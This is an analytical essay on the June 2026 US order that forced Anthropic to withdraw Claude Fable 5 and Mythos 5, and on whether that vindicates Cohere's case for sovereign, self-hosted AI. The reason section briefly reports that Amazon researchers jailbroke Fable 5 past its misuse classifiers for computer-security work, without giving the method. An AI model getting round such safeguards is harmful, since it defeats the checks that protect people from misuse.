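# Did the June 2026 Anthropic ban prove Cohere right about sovereign AI?

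## The June 2026 order and the two companies in the argument

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce barred Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest and strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a government licence. Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

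The June order revived interest in sovereign AI. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, defines it as the idea that countries should control the models, infrastructure and data beneath their critical technology, and should not depend on systems that a foreign government can restrict or withdraw. People differ a good deal on what a country has to control. Some care mostly about where the data is stored, others about who operates the machines, who made the model, whose law binds the supplier or where the chips come from. Nolan reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, concluded from the order that if others control your infrastructure, they can unplug it. In Canada, the idea was already associated with Cohere, a Toronto developer that sells AI to businesses and governments on the promise that they can run it themselves.

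### What the customer holds

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training finds good values for them, and anyone with a copy of the trained weights and suitable computers can run the model. Much of the argument over sovereign AI is about who has that copy and whose computers run it.

With hosted access, the supplier keeps the weights and runs the model on computers it owns or rents. The customer sends text over the internet and gets text back, either through a website or through an API, a connection that lets one program call another. At launch, Anthropic offered Fable 5 through subscription plans and through an API at $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output (a token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word). Customers need no special hardware, but they lose the model if the supplier stops providing it. In June,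 customers who reached Fable 5 through the clouds of Amazon, Google or Microsoft lost it too.

On-premises deployment puts the model on computers that the customer controls. The customer buys its own servers and GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in AI, and maintains the installation with Cohere's help. Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview* describes this arrangement and an intermediate option, the virtual private cloud, in which the customer manages the software but rents the machines from a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. The most isolated option is an "air-gapped" installation, which has no connection to outside networks. Cohere offers this on its sales page, *Private deployments*, and assures customers that it has "zero access" to the data they process on such systems. Cohere (2026) conceded in a January post that the cost of buying and running the equipment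 can be prohibitive, particularly for teams that want to grow.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, subject to a licence. On-premises deployment, which is often confused with this, means that the customer runs the model on its own hardware. A bank can run a model with unpublished weights on its own servers under contract. It can also use an open-weight model through another company's website, but then it depends on that website as much as any other hosted customer does. Under an open licence, the developer has no practical way to take back the weights once thousands of people have saved them.

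An export control is a legal rule that requires government permission before a technology reaches foreign countries or foreign nationals. Under US rules, releasing a technology to a foreign national who works in a company's US office can count as an export. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it explains how an export order could apply to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco. Whether typing questions into a model on an American server counts as an export is a separate question, and the law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls the government's position on it novel.

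### From launch to return

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two names for the same model. Fable 5, the version for the general public, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check conversations for signs of misuse. When a classifier flagged a request, for example about cyberattacks or risky biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies in a programme called Project Glasswing. Governments also wanted the Mythos models. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) reports that Canada's government had obtained access to Mythos earlier in June.

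Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints its report. Until further notice, Anthropic had to obtain a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He made no exception for allied countries or for foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, who could no longer use the model it had just released.

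The order's text restricted access only for foreigners. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so the company withdrew both models from all customers the same evening. As a result, Americans also lost access to models they were buying from a supplier in their own country.

The cut-off was also narrow in the models it covered. Anthropic told customers that night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that all its other models would keep working. These included Opus 4.8, so anyone who had lost Fable 5 could fall back on another Anthropic model in the same account. Switching was not always simple, however. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, that a business might have the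 model built into internal tools or automated workflows. It advised companies to find every such connection and to check their own policies and customer commitments before sending the work to a substitute.

Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. The first relaxation came on 26 June and favoured Americans. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5, the model the general public had been using, remained unavailable.

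On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, but it was less certain when foreign organisations in Project Glasswing would regain access to Mythos 5. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still working with the government to widen access to that model among its domestic and international partners.

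### The reason for the order, and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick did not explain in his first letter why the restriction was necessary. He only cited laws that let the government control civilian technology that a hostile country's military intelligence might use. Anthropic inferred that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to do some computer-security work that its classifiers were supposed to block, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with senior officials the day before the order.

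Accounts differ on what happened in between. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the administration then reluctantly issued the order. An unnamed official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called the order "a last resort". Another, in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, complained that the company had not taken the request seriously. A person close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a demand to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Apart from Sacks's post, these accounts come mostly from anonymous sources, and it is hard to choose between them.

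The government may have had a second motive. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that some in the government suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to the model. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it. A month later, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, gave the public reason to a House committee. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, in testimony reported by S&P Global (2026), but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of letting the model spread. Pressed on whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This seems at odds with Anthropic's report that researchers from the same centre had tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and judged them extraordinarily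 strong.

Anthropic's main reply was that the finding was minor. It tested a range of other models, including weaker ones of its own and some from competitors, and reported that they could do the same work that Amazon had got Fable 5 to do. If so, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result, though it did name the models it tried. It also argued that no developer can yet build safeguards that nobody can get around, so a standard that requires recalling a model over one narrow bypass would stop every new release in the industry. Anthropic has said that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute, and it complained that a private letter on a Friday evening did not meet that description.

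Most of this quarrel is irrelevant to users outside the United States. None of these accounts depends on anything a Canadian or European customer had done.

### The terms of the return

Lutnick lifted the controls in exchange for promises. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), which relies on a copy of the letter that Reuters saw, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. The department may bring the restrictions back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises.

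In its own, longer version, Anthropic said it would let government evaluators test models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and the models' safeguards, before broad release. It would also tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. It had trained a new classifier that, by its count, blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also raised more false alarms. Anthropic warned that for some weeks a number of routine coding and debugging requests would go to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was therefore slightly more restrictive than before when customers got it back on 1 July.

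Anthropic made all these promises to the US government. The reported terms don't entitle foreign customers to advance notice of another cut-off or a say in whether one happens.

### Cohere

Cohere played no part in this. Three former computer science students at the University of Toronto, Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang, founded the company, and Gomez runs it. It has no consumer chatbot. BetaKit's *Canada's AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls* (2026), an admiring profile from the Canadian technology outlet shortly before the order, describes how companies install Cohere's language models on their own infrastructure because much of their useful data is too sensitive to send to someone else's data centre. Cohere's customers and partners include the telephone company Bell, the German software firm SAP and Fujitsu in Japan. Gomez has said that Cohere can neither see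 the data passing through its models nor shut them off, and that it depends on outsiders only for chips.

That description fits some of Cohere's products better than others. The profile places Model Vault inside the customer's environment, but Cohere's *Model Vault* documentation says the customer gets dedicated processors while Cohere handles maintenance, deployments and updates. In terms of the risk of a cut-off, this arrangement looks much closer to hosted access.

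Cohere also doesn't sell quite what Anthropic sells. Its Command A models run on just two GPUs, and Frosst says the company has spent "orders of magnitude less" on training than some competitors. Customers use the models to file expenses and summarise contracts. Frosst counts Canada among the four countries at the frontier of the AI race because of Cohere, but his motto is "not AGI but ROI", meaning return on investment rather than the artificial general intelligence that larger developers say they are pursuing.

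Cohere's national standing has grown since the summer. In the autumn the Canadian government announced that it would buy a stake of up to $1.6 billion, according to the University of Toronto's *AI company Cohere, founded by U of T alumni*. Potter (2026), in *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere*, adds that the money comes with a promise to stay Canadian. But on 16 September Cohere announced that it had signed a merger agreement with Aleph Alpha, a German AI developer, that would give the combined firm headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin. Regulators had not yet approved the merger at that point.

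In June, Gomez called the order a "massive wake-up call", and Cohere reported a rush of enquiries. Shortly before the order became known, Frosst had recorded an interview for BetaKit's podcast in which he warned against building on technology from a single country that occasionally shuts off access. BetaKit published the interview on 17 June, when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still unavailable and had no return date. In his introduction to *Did the Anthropic model ban prove Cohere is right about sovereign AI?*, Soltys (2026) asked listeners whether the ban had just proved Cohere right.

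## What Nick Frosst claimed and what would prove it right

Frosst warned Soltys that if all your technology comes from one country, and that country decides to cut off your access every now and again, "that's not a foundation you can build on". Soltys notes that they recorded the episode during Toronto Tech Week, which BetaKit (2025) had announced for 25 to 29 May. Those dates put the interview about two weeks before Lutnick's letter, although BetaKit's headline makes the warning sound like a comment on the ban.

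Frosst had made much the same point the year before. Hemmadi (2025), in *Cohere and Mistral see the upside*, quotes him telling a podcast that America had shown itself "willing to turn off access to tech, based on political reasons". The obvious precedent then was successive US administrations' restrictions on semiconductor exports. Some defence analysts in NATO countries also worried about a "kill switch" in American-made weapons. Frosst gave his warning before the ban, but he named no date, company or type of model. He was describing something that happens "every now and again", so several years without a cutoff would not necessarily have proved him wrong. He also had a commercial interest in being believed.

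### What Frosst means by sovereignty

Frosst told Canadian public servants that when people say "sovereignty", he thinks of "autonomy" or "agency" instead (Canada School of Public Service, *GC Data Conference 2026 Fireside Chat*, 2026). He cares about whether nations, companies and individuals control what is happening to them.

Frosst doesn't think a country has to make everything itself. In BetaKit's profile he concedes that sovereign AI can sound like "protectionism in a nicer font", and he compares it with electricity. Ontario gets roughly 55% of its power from nuclear plants and works with people in other countries to keep them running, but Ontario makes the decisions that keep the power on. The comparison suits a model that a customer has already installed on its own servers, because the model keeps working if a foreign partner withdraws, though improvements and spare parts may stop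 arriving.

Frosst also thinks of AI as infrastructure, like roads or power stations, which countries should be able to build for themselves. But only about ten companies in four countries make large language models from scratch, he said in First Time Founders' *Is Cohere the Next AI Powerhouse?* (2026), because the work is more like building a rocket than writing ordinary software. It takes a great deal of computing power and data, and a large, experienced team working closely together. When the interviewer asked whether the country with the best AI would become the most powerful force in the world, Frosst called that "a little extreme". His answer matters to his case because if having the best model isn't decisive, a buyer gives up less by choosing a somewhat weaker one.

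His account of how Cohere differs from its American rivals follows from the same view. Frosst doubts that the current type of model will lead to artificial general intelligence and thinks it is most useful for office work. A typical user of North, Cohere's workplace assistant, might ask it to read an email about a meeting, check the client's sales records and put the results in a table. BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric* describes Cohere's bet on smaller, customised models for such jobs. Frosst told the public servants that customers can run these models on their own machines, even "up in the Arctic if they want".

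Frosst also wants customers to have more say over what a model refuses to do. In *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst on sovereign AI and building the future*, Romanska (2026) reports that he thinks a model should follow the instructions its deployer puts before each conversation, "And that's it." For example, a business could forbid help with hacking, while a security agency could allow it in order to test its own defences. Anthropic, by contrast, decided for all Fable 5 users which requests its classifiers would divert to an older model.

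Frosst overstates his case when he says Cohere is the only one of the ten companies focused on giving users control. The French developer Mistral publishes its models and lets clients run them on their own hardware. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told Hemmadi that customers need the "turn off and turn on" button.

A panel Frosst joined on 27 May, the same week as the podcast, may be the best guide to what he meant by a foundation. He said the right way to supply AI is to release models that people can run locally and privately, so that the technology "can't be shut off by whoever made the model" (CEOInterviews' *Nick Frosst on AI*). Once the ban was under way, Gomez was blunter. He told Fortune (2026) that renting AI instead of owning it "is a national security risk", and urged democracies to build systems they control from end to end.

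### Five things to control

Sean Mullin and Jaxson Khan, of the University of Toronto's Munk School, define AI sovereignty as "freedom from coercion", according to GoGeomatics' *The Sovereign Illusion*. That is a reasonable goal, but it leaves open what a country or company has to control to be free. People who talk about sovereign AI usually mean one or more of five things.

The location of the data is the easiest part of sovereignty to arrange, because a supplier only has to rent space in a data centre inside the country. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, defined sovereignty in 2025 as control over citizens' data and the ability to adapt AI to local languages and cultures. An American company can offer both and still be able to cut off access, so even a Canadian firm that stored all its data in Montreal would have lost Fable 5 on 12 June.

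Others care about who operates the system day to day. In the United Arab Emirates, a 2024 deal gave Microsoft operational control of physical infrastructure owned by G42, a state-aligned technology group. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls this a hybrid, because the machines are Emirati-owned and on Emirati soil but an American company makes many of the decisions about security and compliance. Michel Richer, who runs the AI business of Cohere's partner Bell, wants to rule out this kind of foreign control. He told BetaKit that nobody in an outside jurisdiction should see the data or "decide what runs and what doesn't".

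A customer may own the building and employ the operators, yet send every question to a model whose weights are held by a supplier abroad. One of Gomez's tests of sovereignty, in Fortune (2026), is whether the customer could carry on if the provider's services shut down. The customer would fail that test without a copy of the weights or a substitute ready to use.

Sovereignty also depends on which country's law binds the supplier. Lutnick could switch off a model in Toronto by writing to Anthropic in San Francisco, because Anthropic has to obey US law. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has a European board and staff and runs only on European soil, so it does well on data location and day-to-day operation, but its parent company is American. Froman, in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, calls such arrangements "quasi-sovereign" and suspects they may be the closest US allies will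 get to real sovereignty.

The law can also apply to the data. Abdi Aidid, a law professor who shared the stage with Frosst at the public servants' conference, explained that under the US CLOUD Act, federal law enforcement can use a legal process to obtain data hosted in the United States or routed through it. This is a good reason to care about jurisdiction, but surveillance is a separate risk from being cut off, since a country could repeal its surveillance laws and still be able to cut off its customers.

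The last candidate is the supply of chips and cloud services, and Cohere itself is an example. In 2024 the Canadian government gave it $240 million towards a $725 million data centre in Cambridge, Ontario. Unpublished's *Cohere Is Canada's Biggest AI Hope. Why Is It So American?* (2025) reports that Cohere's partner in the project is CoreWeave, an American cloud company. Research Money's *Why sovereign AI must mean more than infrastructure* adds that CoreWeave is building the centre and Cohere will be its anchor tenant. The data would be in Ontario and the model would be Canadian, but the cloud supplier would be a New Jersey company. Geoff Gordon, who runs a competing cloud business in Calgary, found it "just ridiculous" that federal money should go to an American firm. Frosst responded that he hoped to see Canadian companies offering the same kind of infrastructure.

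It would be unfair to single out Cohere for this. AcademicJobs, citing the Munk School, reports that Nvidia has 92% of the GPU market and Canada has 0.7% of the world's AI computing power. Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country can control the whole chain. If sovereignty requires domestic chips, practically nobody has it and the word doesn't help a buyer.

These five things also matter on different timescales. A supplier that hosts a model can withdraw it in an evening. If a government blocks new chips, the ones already installed keep working, and the customer is affected when it wants to expand or when something breaks. A copy of a model and machines to run it on are the most useful things to have in a sudden cut-off like the one in June.

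### From a warning to a purchase

Neither Frosst nor Gomez has set out his case as a formal argument. But suppose a company reads about the ban and moves its work from Anthropic to Cohere as a result. To justify the move, it needs something like this:

1. A foreign government can cut off access to an AI model, and sometimes will.
2. The loss is serious enough to outweigh what the better model offers.
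3. A supplier like Cohere removes the exposure.
4. No other remedy does so better.
5. Therefore, buyers should choose such a supplier.

Frosst has openly defended the first step since at least 2025. He supports the second indirectly, through his view that office work doesn't need the most powerful model. He says a lot about the third, mostly about models that run in the customer's own environment, and much less about the fourth. His best support for the fourth is his count of ten companies in four countries, which leaves very few suppliers for a buyer who rules out American and Chinese ones. But a buyer could also download an open-weight model, whoever made it, or keep Anthropic and add a second supplier.

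A little arithmetic shows how the steps depend on one another. Let *p* be the chance of a cut-off in a given year if the company stays with the American model, and *q* the chance if it moves to Cohere. Let *L* be the loss from one cut-off, and *A* the yearly advantage of the American model after allowing for any difference in price. Moving pays, on average, only if

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *A*.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a cut-off would cost the company $1 million and the American model is worth an extra $100,000 a year. Switching suppliers then makes sense only if it lowers the yearly chance of a cut-off by more than ten percentage points. If the company sets up a decent, inexpensive fallback model that reduces the loss from a cut-off to $100,000, switching would have to lower that chance by more than 100 points, which is impossible. Switching would therefore no longer make sense, even though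 a cut-off is as likely as before.

That is why the fourth step can't be left out. The ban shows that *p* is above zero and gives one example of *L*, for a cut-off that lasted 18 days and left Anthropic's other models running. It provides almost no evidence about *q*, because nobody tried to cut off Cohere's customers.

### What Frosst's sentence supports

The claim on the podcast is much more modest than the five-step argument. It is that you have a poor foundation if *all* of your technology comes from a *single* country and that country sometimes shuts off your access. A buyer can accept this and avoid the problem by using technology from more than one country. For example, a bank could do most of its work with Claude and keep a French model ready as a substitute, or a hospital could use an American model for research and a Canadian one for patient records.

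It follows that organisations should not depend wholly on one country. This conclusion commits them to little, but it isn't trivial, because many organisations do depend on one country. The stronger conclusion, that they should buy from a supplier like Cohere, needs all four premises above.

The sentence also causes trouble for Cohere if you take it literally. A Japanese manufacturer that bought all its AI from Cohere would be getting its technology from a single country, Canada. Aidid, speaking in favour of Canadian AI, said Canada benefits because Cohere answers to Canadian institutions. He also said that a country without its own developer has to bet that the laws of the supplier's country will suit its values. By that reasoning, the Japanese manufacturer would be betting on Canada's laws.

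Frosst could reply that Canada isn't in the habit of cutting people off, and that if it ever tried, the customer would still have the model on its own servers. The second point seems right to me, but it doesn't depend on the model being Canadian. A customer running an American open-weight model on the same servers would be just as hard to cut off. And a Canadian company that hosts its model for customers can switch it off whenever Canadian law or its own interests require.

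Frosst tends to conflate customers' possession of the model with the supplier's nationality. On the May panel he stressed possession, and to the public servants he described Cohere as "a sovereign AI company" with Canadian roots. Cohere has raised most of its capital outside Canada, and he doesn't think that makes it "any less sovereign" (CEOInterviews' *Nick Frosst on sovereignty*). He is right if sovereignty depends on customers holding the model, since foreign shareholders have no access to a customer's servers. But if the supplier's nationality matters, he still needs to explain why the foreign capital doesn't.

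At other times he seems content with the weak conclusion, and someone who had never heard of Cohere could agree with most of what he says. Romanska paraphrases him as warning that a few outside providers create a single point of failure, and wanting a diversified AI ecosystem under local control. On First Time Founders he said that having technology from other places was good for the world.

### What the ban can be evidence for

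Two doctors might both expect a patient's fever to return, but one recommends a new drug and the other recommends rest. If the fever returns, both were right about that, but its return doesn't show which treatment works.

Statisticians put the point in terms of likelihoods. An event favours one view over another only if it was more probable on the first view than on the second. If you start with some odds between the two views, you multiply them by this ratio:

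probability of the event on the first view ÷ probability of the event on the second view.

Suppose Frosst had put the chance of a cut-off in 2026 at 20%, and a complacent buyer had put it at 1%. The ban would then multiply the odds in favour of Frosst's picture of the world by 20. But if someone who recommends using several suppliers had also said 20%, the ratio between that person's view and Frosst's would be one, and the odds would stay exactly where they were. (Nobody published such figures, as far as the record goes, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them.)

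Many of Frosst's rivals expected trouble. In February 2026, four months before the order, Tanner and colleagues wrote that export controls had underlined "the dangers of being cut off from essential technologies". They also thought that tariffs and threats against allies had made the American supply of AI look less dependable. Yet they recommended what they call managed interdependence, in which a country works out where it depends on others, buys from several suppliers and makes it easy to switch. In the spring, Mullin and Khan similarly warned that too much dependence on foreign suppliers invites economic coercion, as Lowey (2026) reports in *Fully sovereign AI is not possible for Canada*. Their report said Ottawa could avoid relying on foreign-controlled models by supporting Cohere or pooling computing power, according to Hemmadi (2026) in *Canada needs data centres and its own cloud for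 AI sovereignty*.

The ban therefore can do little to settle the argument between these people and Cohere. It is mainly evidence against those who thought a cut-off was far-fetched, or that Washington would impose one only on an adversary.

Those who would rather negotiate are a harder case. Froman wrote in February that countries such as India need "assured access" to AI while they manage the risks of depending on foreigners. Anyone who wants an assurance presumably fears losing access without one, so the ban was no great surprise on this view either. But anyone who thought friendly relations with Washington were assurance enough had reason to expect an exemption for allies, and Lutnick made none. The ban should lower their confidence in that view. That isn't necessarily a reason to favor Cohere's, because a second supplier in another country would also have helped.

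The weak conclusion needs fairly little proof. It is enough that a government cut off customers in friendly countries who had done nothing to provoke it, and that they lost something they couldn't immediately replace. Testing the strong conclusion would mean comparing how different buyers fared. It would support Cohere if organisations that ran its models themselves worked through a cut-off undisturbed while those with several hosted suppliers lost days of work. The case would be stronger if the first group hadn't lost more through weaker results in ordinary months than it saved during the cut-off. Evidence against Cohere would include a US order that reached it through its chips or cloud partners, or Anthropic customers who switched to a fallback over the weekend and barely noticed.

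The experts who preferred other remedies have not changed their minds since June. At a webinar held two months after the order, technology and policy specialists still thought Canada could address its concerns without building and owning all the technology (Lowey, 2026, *Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues*). They pointed to France and Germany, which use American cloud services and models under local rules. The ban had given them little reason to reconsider, since most of them had never counted on uninterrupted access.

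## Whether the United States can and will cut off foreign users

The argument for switching to Cohere starts from the claim that a foreign government can cut off access to an AI model, and sometimes will. The United States can do so in practice, since Lutnick did it with one letter, but it is much less certain that the law allowed him to. Whether the US government is likely to do it again depends mostly on what it has done since.

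### The letter and the law behind it

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority over exports of "dual-use" goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. The bureau usually works from a published list of controlled items, but it can also privately send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a specified export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation would need. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* adds that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and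 chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and that broader public restrictions often follow.

Lutnick gave two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Act that permits "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. He mentioned that risk in the letter, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of regulation odd because it concerns a few countries, yet Lutnick applied it to foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the worry some factual basis, but knows of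 no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States because of the rule on deemed exports, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule applies to an engineer from Toronto on a temporary visa but not to one with a green card, because the regulations don't treat lawful permanent residents as foreign persons.

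### Whether using a model is an export

The rule applies only if the company "releases" technology. Giving someone a copy of the weights would probably count as a release, but a Fable 5 customer never sees them.

The bureau's past guidance weakens Lutnick's case. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In a 2016 rule, it added that merely potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the bureau doesn't yet have this power.

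The government's best answer may be distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's replies. Someone who asks Fable 5 enough questions can copy some of its abilities without seeing the weights, and Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to ordinary software. With enough effort, an engineer can reconstruct something like a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude that version from deemed exports. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make sharing a program a release, it is hard to see why it should make giving access to a chatbot one.

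Rozenshtein suggests another legal basis. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so the instructions a model gives for a cyberattack might qualify on their own. But Lutnick restricted the two models as a whole, including harmless uses such as help with spreadsheets. To defend that restriction, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disagreed about.

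Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's statutory authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the case may be moot. Even if a judge ruled against him, Congress could still pass the remote access bill, and Mayer Brown notes that the bureau could publish a general control on models above some technical threshold, using a category it keeps for new technologies.

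The weakness of the legal case is therefore little comfort to customers abroad. A letter takes effect the day it arrives, but challenging it in court can take months. Anthropic thought the order was wrong but obeyed it within hours, under threat of criminal penalties. As long as companies respond like that, the government can cut off foreign users before a court decides whether it had the authority to do so.

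### Why Americans lost the models too

The order applied to foreign citizens wherever they were, so it covered a French student in Boston but not an American on holiday in Paris. If it had covered only people outside the United States, Anthropic could have blocked foreign internet addresses and kept serving users at home. But an internet address shows only roughly where a user is, not their citizenship.

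Business customers made it even harder to sort users by nationality, because their sales platforms and coding tools may pass on requests from staff and contractors in several countries. Greenberg Traurig warned that such indirect use could also count as a deemed export. To comply exactly, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of everyone using these tools on a Friday evening, with no grace period.

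A similar order might be easier to carry out next time. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify which users are foreign nationals and to prepare for controls on other models. If suppliers and their customers build nationality checks, they could follow such an order as written and cut off only foreign nationals.

### What Washington has done since

The next restriction came within two weeks and involved OpenAI. On 26 June the company launched GPT-5.6, its newest model, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed course at the government's request. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that foreign customers were excluded altogether. OpenAI complied but objected to the principle, and RANE's *From Laissez-Faire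 to Licensing* (2026) quotes its hope that such a process would not become "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch 12 days later, on 8 July.

This was a delayed launch, not a cut-off, because nobody lost a model they were already using. A firm in Montreal that had built its software on GPT-5.5 could still use it. But the episode shows that the government can keep a new model from foreigners without an export order or a public quarrel like the one it had with Anthropic.

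Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos 5 on the same day as that launch, and American institutions again came first. The approval covered their foreign employees, so a Canadian working for a listed American company could use the model again while organisations in Canada waited. Access by then evidently depended more on a person's institution than on their nationality, and the approved institutions were American. Lutnick also reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026).

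Britain's alliance with the United States did not get it an exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that the British government spent the first weekend of the ban asking the White House to restore access, and that a source close to Donald Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. One anonymous source is weak evidence of policy, but the remark is consistent with what happened, since Britain regained Fable 5 when everybody else did. EU officials discussed a trusted-partner scheme with their American counterparts, but Chandler (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*, found that Washington had made no commitment by 22 June. The United States may also be worried about access in allied countries. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model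 Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, apparently including a telecommunications company in South Korea.

Britain ran into a further restriction in the autumn. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, had helped to probe Fable 5's safeguards before launch. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relays The Telegraph's explanation of 11 October that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the institute, and had now dropped the request.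 British businesses lost nothing by this, but Washington had again decided what an ally could see and then reversed the decision within weeks.

### A licensing system in practice

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, thinks these interventions amount to a lasting licensing system. He made the case in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of advanced models and said that nothing in that part of the order authorised mandatory licensing. The Anthropic ban came ten days later, and two weeks after that OpenAI limited its launch at the government's request. Conner argues that the ban implicitly threatens every other developer, so government requests are voluntary in name only. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be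 Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June. Its author had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order, before the ban and OpenAI's limited launch.

Conner can't show why OpenAI agreed, though fear of the same treatment is a reasonable guess. His evidence in August was one cut-off, one delayed launch and a framework that no outsider had read. That shows the government now has a say over when new models come out, but it is weaker evidence that customers will keep losing models they already have. A working licensing system might make such losses rarer, because officials would raise their objections before launch, when no business yet depends on the model. Anthropic's promise to let the government test its models early suggests that objections could come sooner. Foreign buyers would then have more reason to fear getting new models late than losing old ones.

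They can't check, because the rules are secret. The White House announced on 3 August that the testing framework was final, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that it had not disclosed the document, the tests or a starting date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found no change in September. In October, writing for Lawfare, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what the public still didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, had sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but officials declined to produce the key ones in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses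 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. As of December 2026, the framework appears to remain secret, though companies may already be following it.

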